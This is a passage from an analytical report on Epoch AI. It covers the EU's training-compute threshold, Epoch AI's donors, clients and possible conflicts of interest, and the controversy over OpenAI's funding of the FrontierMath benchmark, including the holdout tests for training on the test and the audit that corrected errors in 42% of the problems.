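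Epoch AI's estimates for closed models are too rough to prove that a company broke the law, but they are good enough to justify a request for information, which the AI Office has the power to make. The office could then use the developer's own records. Epoch AI's list is less useful for recent models, because it has so few compute estimates for them.

### Attempts to change the European threshold

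The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a way of amending details of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 says that it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though the Commission's questions and answers say only that it "may". According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the Commission has acknowledged in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy and that its approach may change.

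France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member countries in September 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The threshold does not appear to have changed since.

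Epoch AI's list gives some idea of how raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would affect European companies. It includes two Mistral models, at 1.1×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, both well below that level. Mistral would then have no duties under the compute presumption for models of that size, unless the Commission designated one individually.

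## Who pays for Epoch AI, and what conflicts of interest follow?

Donations pay for most of Epoch AI's work. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million, or 96% of the money from listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch AI also earns money from AI companies, governments and investors, some of which appear in its data or rely on its figures. It names most of these clients but doesn't publish what they paid.

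### The donors

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more on its funding page. As of November 17, 2026, the listed donations totaled $50.1 million, not counting one grant without a stated amount.

| Donor | Total | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
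| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | Tracking AI models for biology |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Pilot for a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems |

Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total funding for Epoch AI came in one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. In January, Epoch AI had been trying to raise $3 million and thought it could put another $10 million to good use. The grant would cover about four and a half years of spending at the 2025 rate, though spending has been growing quickly. Epoch AI already depended on Coefficient Giving, whose share was about 93% before October.

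Most of Coefficient Giving's money is general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it chooses. The exceptions are $2.74 million for the data center tracker in March 2026, $600,000 for computing costs that July, and $70,000 in 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

### How much clients pay

Epoch AI's 2024 tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows revenue of $180,010, of which $100,000 was payment for services and the rest was donations. The payment probably came from a single client, which isn't named. The return adds up the amount each customer paid above $5,000, and the total is $95,000, as it would be if one customer had paid the full $100,000.

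The 2024 return covers only the new legal entity, and Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor still handled most of the money that year. The return leaves out Coefficient Giving's $4.1 million grant from 2024, for example, so we can't conclude from it that clients provide over half of Epoch AI's income. The return for 2025, the first year of independence, should be much more informative.

Epoch AI's own totals for 2025 suggest that client income was small, but they are hard to interpret. It raised $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators", and the donations it lists for that year come to almost $10 million. That leaves about $350,000 for client fees, the Schmidt Sciences grant and all smaller donations. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, so they would have brought in less than $27,000 each on average. That seems low for an organization that aims to charge at least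 as much as industry consultants. Some projects may have been very small, or the $10.3 million may leave out fees that Epoch AI counted elsewhere.

### The client list

The funding page lists 13 clients. The table groups them by type.

| Type | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); an audit of its data and a solution checker for the unsolved-problems benchmark (2026) |
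| AI company | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| AI company | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| AI company | Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| AI company | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Government | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024–25) |
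| Government | ARIA | Data Insight on generations of AI chips (2025) |
| Government | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| Investor | Bridgewater Associates | Consultations (2025–26) |
| Investor | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on scaling reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Research organization | AI Index | Report on AI development costs and a study of AI applications (2024–25) |
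| Research organization | EPRI, an energy nonprofit | Report on power demand for AI training (2024–25) |
| Research organization | METR | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |

The list's biggest omission is contract values. A $30,000 contract and a $3 million contract would look the same on it, although the second would give Epoch AI far more reason to keep the client happy. Epoch AI also says that it may leave out engagements under $30,000, so a company that isn't listed may still have paid it.

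The page is incomplete in other ways. It mentions one joint report with Google DeepMind, but the impact report describes two pieces of research that DeepMind commissioned. The page lists the EU AI Office only under 2026, while the impact report includes it among the paid consultations of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page listed Sentinel Bio as a collaborator in early 2025 and now lists it as a donor. In June 2025, Sevilla described the work for Sentinel Bio as a paid service, for which the client received a brief private report. A donation for a particular project can therefore be hard to tell apart from a commission.

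### One donor with views on AI risk

Coefficient Giving has a position on the subject that Epoch AI measures. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance asks for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its staff also use Epoch AI's figures to decide where to give money. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance and policy program, told Epoch AI that his team's strategy depends on when advanced AI is likely to arrive, and that the team often takes numbers for that analysis from Epoch AI's reports.

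A donor like this has little reason to ask for a false number, since it would be misleading itself. Bias is more likely to enter through judgment calls. Evidence of fast progress makes AI risk seem more urgent, so staff who hope for another grant might look harder for an acceleration than for a slowdown, or choose the steeper of two defensible trend lines. One such judgment call, whether to include the two AlphaGo systems, noticeably changes the growth rate for training compute.

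Funding for specific projects also affects which data Epoch AI produces. Governments have detailed public data on AI data centers partly because Coefficient Giving paid for the tracker. Epoch AI had to look for funders for work on other subjects, such as how AI use differs between countries.

There is some evidence that Epoch AI's staff don't simply adopt their main donor's views. In public posts in April 2025, Sevilla wrote that he supported faster AI development and was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but that he worried about concentration of power. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humanity overall at 15%. Coefficient Giving, which funds work on catastrophic risk, might have objected to some of this, but it made its largest grant 18 months later.

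Still, Epoch AI would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving's money. Its other listed donors have given $2.2 million in total, less than half of what it spent in 2025 alone. Its staff know without being told that upsetting Coefficient Giving would be costly.

### Paid tests of clients' models

In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI for in-depth evaluations of how well Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think do mathematics. A company that dislikes its evaluation can hire someone else next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. The evaluator has little room for leniency in the score if each answer is either right or wrong, but has more in the written assessment and in the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets.

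Even an honest evaluator can give the public a lopsided picture, because the client chooses which tests to commission. Companies will mostly pay for tests they expect their models to do well on. Epoch AI partly corrects for this by also testing publicly available models on its own initiative.

A small bias could change a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. OpenAI was a client that year, while Anthropic's only listed contract was the small pilot in 2024. Nothing suggests that these relationships affected either score, but an outsider looking only at the ranking couldn't rule it out.

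Epoch AI has also published findings that were probably unwelcome to a client. For example, the year after xAI paid for its evaluation, Epoch AI's satellite imagery contradicted Elon Musk's claim about the capacity of Colossus 2.

Confidentiality could become a bigger problem than bias in favor of AI companies. In his June 2025 statement, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI was considering testing models before their release, but he was concerned that the companies would require nondisclosure agreements, which could prevent Epoch AI from sharing what it learned.

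### Google DeepMind's two commissions

Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, which extends current trends in compute, power and data and then examines what might stop them. Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably overcome each obstacle. This conclusion is convenient for a company investing heavily in AI, because it makes investors more willing to pay for data centers and officials more willing to approve them.

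The report's framing may matter more than any single number in it. The report starts from the trend and then looks for obstacles, which makes continued growth the default, so a reader who doubts it has to show what will go wrong. It could reasonably have started from how rarely any industry keeps up such growth. But the report includes points that don't help DeepMind, such as a possible shortage of public text, and its assumptions are published, so a ministry can replace the ones it doubts.

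DeepMind also commissioned *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. A company whose models the index ranks therefore helped design the method. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company applies the method to its internal models and is working on extending it to forecast dangerous capabilities.

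A biased index could favor Google's models by giving more influence to benchmarks on which they do well. The September 2026 ranking shows no sign of this, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places. The statistical method wasn't invented for AI companies, and Epoch AI says it launched the index independently. Anyone can check for bias by downloading the benchmark scores, removing some benchmarks and fitting the model again.

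### Governments that are both clients and readers

Epoch AI says it prefers to work with organizations that make important decisions about AI, "especially in government". As a result, some officials who use its public figures also pay for its private advice. The EU AI Office, for example, is a client. It enforces the duties attached to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and can consult Epoch AI's list of models above it. Sevilla also co-wrote the European Commission's study of that threshold.

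The British government's science department, AI Security Institute and research funding agency have all paid Epoch AI for work. The AI Security Institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which cites Epoch AI repeatedly.

A contractor in this position might hesitate to publish a figure that embarrasses its client, such as an estimate that a new rule will cover far more companies than the government promised. Private advice also creates a fairness problem. If the AI Office relied on a confidential estimate of a company's training compute, neither competitors nor the public could check that estimate.

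Epoch AI publishes figures that are inconvenient for regulators, such as its forecast of how many models will exceed a fixed compute threshold. Having both regulators and AI companies as clients may also help keep it impartial, because a figure that favored one side would annoy the other. How much this helps depends on how much each side pays.

### Stocks and investors

Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of what it calls a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will give it more money when its work matters most. If AI grows quickly, for instance, the shares should rise just as governments and others need more information about AI.

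Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip sales, data center construction and AI revenue, and optimistic figures could raise the price of the shares it owns. Its staff also know each estimate before the public does. Estimates of chip sales probably have little effect on prices, because Epoch AI bases them largely on revenue that companies have already reported. A satellite image showing that a large data center is months behind schedule could be more valuable to an investor.

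Epoch AI doesn't state on its funding page how much it has invested or in which companies, and it gives no rule there about trading before it publishes new data. A government client could reasonably ask about either.

Epoch AI provides private reports that explain how its research applies to a client's situation, so investor clients such as Bridgewater or Sequoia may get an interpretation that officials never see. Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* states that nothing in a consultation is financial or investment advice. The disclaimer may protect Epoch AI legally, but a fund can still trade on what it learns.

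### The board

A charity's board normally decides how to handle conflicts like these. In January 2026, Epoch AI had four board members: Jaime Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Sevilla runs the organization, and California Secretary of State records list de la Lama as its secretary and chief financial officer, so half the board would be overseeing its own work. Davidson and Cotra have both worked for Epoch AI's main donor, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

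These ties could make the board less willing to turn down a profitable contract or to disagree with Coefficient Giving. They are fairly ordinary for small charities, which usually recruit board members who know their field. Few people know much about measuring AI progress, and many of those who do have worked for a funder, an AI company or Epoch AI itself. A member from a national statistics office would bring a more independent view. Epoch AI does not appear to publish a rule on when board members must stay out of a decision.

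### The Mechanize departures

Until 2025, Tamay Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch AI, and the new charity's official filings named him as president or chief executive. In April 2025, he launched Mechanize with two Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems, with the eventual goal of automating all work. Mechanize described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*).

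Barnett had left Epoch AI by then, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Press reports named only these three, but Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu had left with three other employees.

Much of the criticism came from people who worry about AI risk. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic wrote that Epoch AI's research now seemed to have fed directly into the development of more capable AI. Others argued that donors had paid for research to make AI safer, and that Mechanize's founders were using what they had learned to speed up AI development. Some asked whether Mechanize would use Epoch AI's benchmarks, and whether it would pay for them. Epoch AI shared the announcement on social media and wished the founders well, which some took as an endorsement.

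Barnett rejected the accusations. He wrote that Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to make substantial use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grants that had supported him never required anyone to slow AI down. One critic replied that this wording allowed some use of the earlier work.

Sevilla responded for Epoch AI in his June 2025 statement, writing that Epoch AI's purpose is not to start companies, but that it employs people with different beliefs about AI and expects some of them to leave. He added that it might negotiate a deal at a fair price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there. He didn't say whether it had made such a deal with Mechanize.

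Most of this argument was about loyalty to donors, but officials have more reason to ask whether the Mechanize founders' plans affected Epoch AI's research while they still worked there. Epoch AI had run pilots for benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to Mechanize's business. In 2025 it also released GATE, an economic model in which automation can lead to explosive growth. That fits Mechanize's pitch well, but people who expect such growth have reason both to model it and to start a company based on it. Epoch AI says the model still needs calibrating with real data, so a finance ministry shouldn't treat its results as a forecast in any case.

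The compute and hardware databases are much less exposed to this conflict. Mechanize had little to gain from a wrong estimate of how many chips Google owns, and the evidence for many of these estimates is public.

### What an outsider can check

Epoch AI's main safeguards are public data and methods, control over what it publishes, and disclosure of who pays. These safeguards differ a good deal in how well outsiders can confirm that they work.

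| Safeguard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Open data and methods | Most estimates, by repeating the calculation; not the private records on Chinese clusters or private benchmark problems |
| Editorial independence | Whether unwelcome findings appear; not what the contracts say |
| List of donors | Total donations against tax returns; individual grants where the donor also publishes them |
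| List of clients | Which clients Epoch AI names; not the amounts or whether anyone is missing |
| No lobbying | The tax return for 2024, which reports none |

Epoch AI added editorial independence to its published criteria for choosing clients fairly recently. The list in Sevilla's June 2025 statement didn't include it, although he promised elsewhere in the statement never to tailor findings to fit a narrative. The current wording covers "publishable outputs", so it doesn't cover private reports. It also can't protect against a contract that gives the client control of the material itself. For example, OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

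In Epoch AI's early days, staff also announced what they intended to publish so that colleagues could object. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, a team member recalled three in-depth conversations about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. Outsiders can't tell whether the publications were already sound or the objections had too little effect.

Epoch AI's disclosure has improved in most respects since early 2025, when it listed only donations above $100,000 and named six collaborators. The threshold is now $70,000, and the list of clients is more than twice as long. The current page lacks the older one's "Conflict of Interest" paragraph, but its answers to common questions include most of the same information.

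The missing contract values may be easiest to get from governments. Public bodies often have to publish their contracts or release them on request, an obligation that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't share. A journalist or member of parliament could ask the British science department or the EU AI Office what it paid and what it received.

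## What did the OpenAI-funded FrontierMath benchmark show about Epoch AI's independence?

Epoch AI let OpenAI pay for the FrontierMath benchmark and own its math problems, and kept OpenAI's role secret until the day OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI has since admitted that it should have been more open with the public and with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, and later test results make it unlikely. But 42% of the problems had errors, which probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did.

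### What FrontierMath measures

Over 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that the answers don't end up in models' training text. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three of the four tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A researcher in the right field typically needs several hours for a problem, and days or weeks for the hardest.

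Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a computer grades the answers. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or an exact formula. Guessing almost never works, because most answers are very large numbers or complicated expressions.

FrontierMath gives a model credit for a correct answer regardless of how the model found it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

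People find the problems hard too. Epoch AI held a competition on a small, unrepresentative set of them, and its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% and all the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%.

### How OpenAI's role became public

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible sponsors and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with a paper that didn't mention OpenAI.

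On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2.0%. That day, Epoch AI added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI didn't mention in that sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

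In January 2025, a former Epoch AI contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that information had been withheld from the mathematicians. The contractor wrote that most of them had believed their work would stay private and be used only by Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, apologized in a reply. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) covered the dispute in Fortune on January 21, and Epoch AI published a fuller clarification later that month.

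### The terms of the agreement

Epoch AI hasn't published the contract, but its clarification and Besiroglu's reply cover the main terms.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who owned the problems? | OpenAI owned all 300 that it had commissioned |
| What could OpenAI see? | All the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 |
| Could Epoch AI test other companies' models? | Yes, and publish the results |
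| Could Epoch AI share the problems with others? | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Could Epoch AI name OpenAI publicly? | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Could Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying? | Yes, but many of them never learned this |
| Could OpenAI train models on the problems? | No, under a verbal agreement |

Critics charged that Epoch AI had concealed OpenAI's role, that OpenAI had an unfair advantage, and that OpenAI might have trained on the test. The evidence for each charge is very different.

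### Concealment

Epoch AI's own account confirms the charge that it concealed OpenAI's sponsorship. Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership before the November announcement, but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI presented o3. In the meantime, it published the benchmark without naming its sponsor.

The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not disclose more sooner. Epoch AI could have told every mathematician that an AI company was funding the benchmark, but it told only some of them. After December 20 it was free to name OpenAI, but it took about another month to explain who owned the problems and who could see them. In its clarification, Epoch AI gives no reason for that delay.

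This information would have changed how people understood the o3 score. Readers of the December announcement could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had taken the test on the same terms as its competitors.

The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post by a supporter of Epoch AI, suggests that some might have declined. One contributor replied that the project had obviously had an industry sponsor from the beginning, and that OpenAI was the most likely one. The contributor had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later felt that staying had been the right decision.

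In a chat archive of the Lean community (2025), whose members use software to check proofs, Jason Rute called the affair "a huge mistake" but thought critics were much too hard on Epoch AI. He pointed out that until recently most benchmarks were public, so any company could train on them. That is a reasonable defense of giving OpenAI access, but not of hiding it, because everyone knows that companies may have trained on a public benchmark.

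### Exclusive access

Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked. People disagree about how much this helped.

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Developers try many changes to a model and keep the ones that improve its scores, and a difficult, reliable test makes useful changes easier to recognize. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* adds that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a second model that grades individual steps of reasoning, though it doesn't claim that OpenAI did so. One commenter replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar test, so the benchmark would have saved the company only a little time.

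OpenAI denies that FrontierMath helped it develop o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in January 2025 that the company had downloaded the problems long after it finalized o3's training data. He said it also looked at the scores only after choosing which version of the model to announce. This is plausible because OpenAI presented o3 less than two months after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. His statement doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

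### The holdout set that wasn't ready

A holdout set can reveal whether a company has trained on the rest of a benchmark, because a model that has learned the solutions to some problems should do much better on them than on comparable problems whose solutions the company never had.

In his January reply, Besiroglu reassured critics that Epoch AI had a holdout set "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but the set was unfinished. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on "the holdout set we are developing". Epoch AI confirmed in its clarification that it was still finalizing the set's 50 problems. So nobody outside OpenAI could have used a holdout set to check the score when the company announced it.

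Besiroglu had also described the set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", although under the agreement OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. That weakens the holdout, because a company with the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

Glazer said on Reddit that Epoch AI would pick the holdout problems at random from a larger set of new ones, as Montti reported for Search Engine Journal. Without random selection, a gap in scores might only mean that one group of problems was harder. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a separate holdout score for o3.

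### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 after OpenAI released the model, and published the result on April 18, 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that o3 scored about 10%.

Several differences could explain the gap without OpenAI having invented its result. The company had changed the model since December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the released version was better suited to everyday use and speed, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer. The two tests also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

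OpenAI had disclosed some of this at the time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributing the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation before answering. In the discussion under another forum post, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that the announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or lower and one of 25% or higher. He was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance. An official who remembered only the 25% would have expected far too much of the model that departments could use.

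Critics also asked whether o3 had solved only the easy problems, since about a quarter of the early benchmark was at the level of student mathematics olympiads. Glazer's figures suggest that it had solved harder ones too. About 40% of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3.

### Training on the test

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". McAleese answered that OpenAI hadn't trained on them or on anything derived from them. The company's promise to Epoch AI was only verbal, which would make it hard to enforce. Outsiders would have had just as much trouble checking whether OpenAI kept a written promise.

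Later test results provide better evidence than these statements. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI had also paid for Tier 4, which has 50 problems. Two are public, OpenAI has another 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the remaining 20 from OpenAI. The table compares scores on the 28 problems OpenAI has with scores on the 20 it doesn't, using results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for the older models.

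| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI didn't have, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce, though those problems may just be easier. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 holdout problems, so a gap there would have to be about 15 percentage points to be significant, and this test could easily miss a small advantage.

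Wholesale memorization would be visible in these results, because a model that had learned 237 solutions should solve nearly all of those problems. GPT-5.4 Pro failed on almost half. The results can't rule out that OpenAI used its access to choose between versions of a model.

The holdout problems also become less secret with use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Epoch AI has to send the problems there, though not the solutions. It ran one DeepSeek model on another provider's servers for data security, but it can't do that with OpenAI's closed models.

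### What Epoch AI changed

In its clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. It now states on the benchmark's pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Its report on GPT-5.4 gives the exact number of problems and solutions OpenAI has.

Epoch AI's 2025 evaluation of xAI's Grok 4 is a good example of the new practice. Epoch AI disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided free computing credits, and stated that it had signed no nondisclosure agreement. It published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48, although technical errors affected eight of the problems. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* called the model's results in mathematics competitions "a small step forward".

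Epoch AI was less thorough in disclosing its work for Google DeepMind, which paid for an evaluation of Gemini Deep Think the same year. In a newsletter item, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro had beaten Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single Tier 4 problem. The item mentions that OpenAI funded FrontierMath but not that DeepMind was also a client, which a reader would have to learn from the funding page. It isn't clear whether DeepMind paid for that test. In 2026, DeepMind paid to have its system evaluated on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI, a competitor, had funded the benchmark and could see part of it.

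### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had serious errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

Both figures were far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags were correct. After people had checked them, it released a corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

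| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 |

The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore mostly made AI look weaker than it was. In October 2025, models had solved 57% of the unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that about 20% were probably too hard for them. The audit later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers. Some of the problems that looked too hard for AI may have had wrong answers in the key.

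The rise in scores is further evidence against training on the test. A model that had memorized the original solutions would have repeated their mistakes and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them.

Epoch AI lists an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI among its client work, but doesn't say on the benchmark's page what OpenAI contributed or which AI systems flagged the errors. The choice of systems matters because a model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the official one. If OpenAI's models did most of the checking, they would tend to find errors that had lowered OpenAI's scores, and could miss errors that had lowered only its competitors' scores. The stable rankings suggest that any such effect was small.

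### The end of Tier 4

Tier 4 lasted little more than a year as a useful test. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025, shortly after the tier's launch, the best model had solved 6.3% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026).

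Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems that remained after the audit removed seven. At least 13 of the 20 holdout problems should have been among those 41, and Astra missed at most one of them. OpenAI's exclusive access therefore can't explain most of the score, unless OpenAI saw the holdout problems during the audit. Epoch AI still says OpenAI has access to only a subset of the problems.

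Epoch AI has since moved to problems that nobody has solved, which avoids some of FrontierMath's weaknesses. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures selected from a public website. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the score doesn't depend on a secret answer key that a sponsor could hold or that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

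### What this means for officials

FrontierMath scores are much less common in official documents than Epoch AI's compute data. The White House report has eight figures that draw on Epoch AI, and none of them shows FrontierMath scores. The International AI Safety Report uses forecasts of future scores that experts made before the audit. Scores on the corrected version are higher partly because the test changed, so if they reach a forecast level early, AI may not have progressed faster than expected.

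Our World in Data republishes scores for Tiers 1–3, so officials could also see them under its name. A January 2026 copy of its data describes the original 350 problems, and anyone who quotes that copy will repeat scores that Epoch AI has since corrected.

The Epoch Capabilities Index probably also uses FrontierMath results. If so, an unfair advantage on FrontierMath would raise the index scores of OpenAI's models only slightly, because the index includes many other benchmarks.

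Readers can infer little about Epoch AI's data on compute and chips from the FrontierMath funding affair. OpenAI owned the benchmark's problems and controlled when Epoch AI could name it as the funder, and outsiders could not see the problems or the contract. But most of Epoch AI's compute and chip estimates use public evidence.

The audit may be more relevant to that data. Epoch AI had mathematicians vet every problem and still greatly underestimated how many were faulty. Its confidence ranges for training compute also depend heavily on staff judgment, which outsiders can rarely check for closed models.
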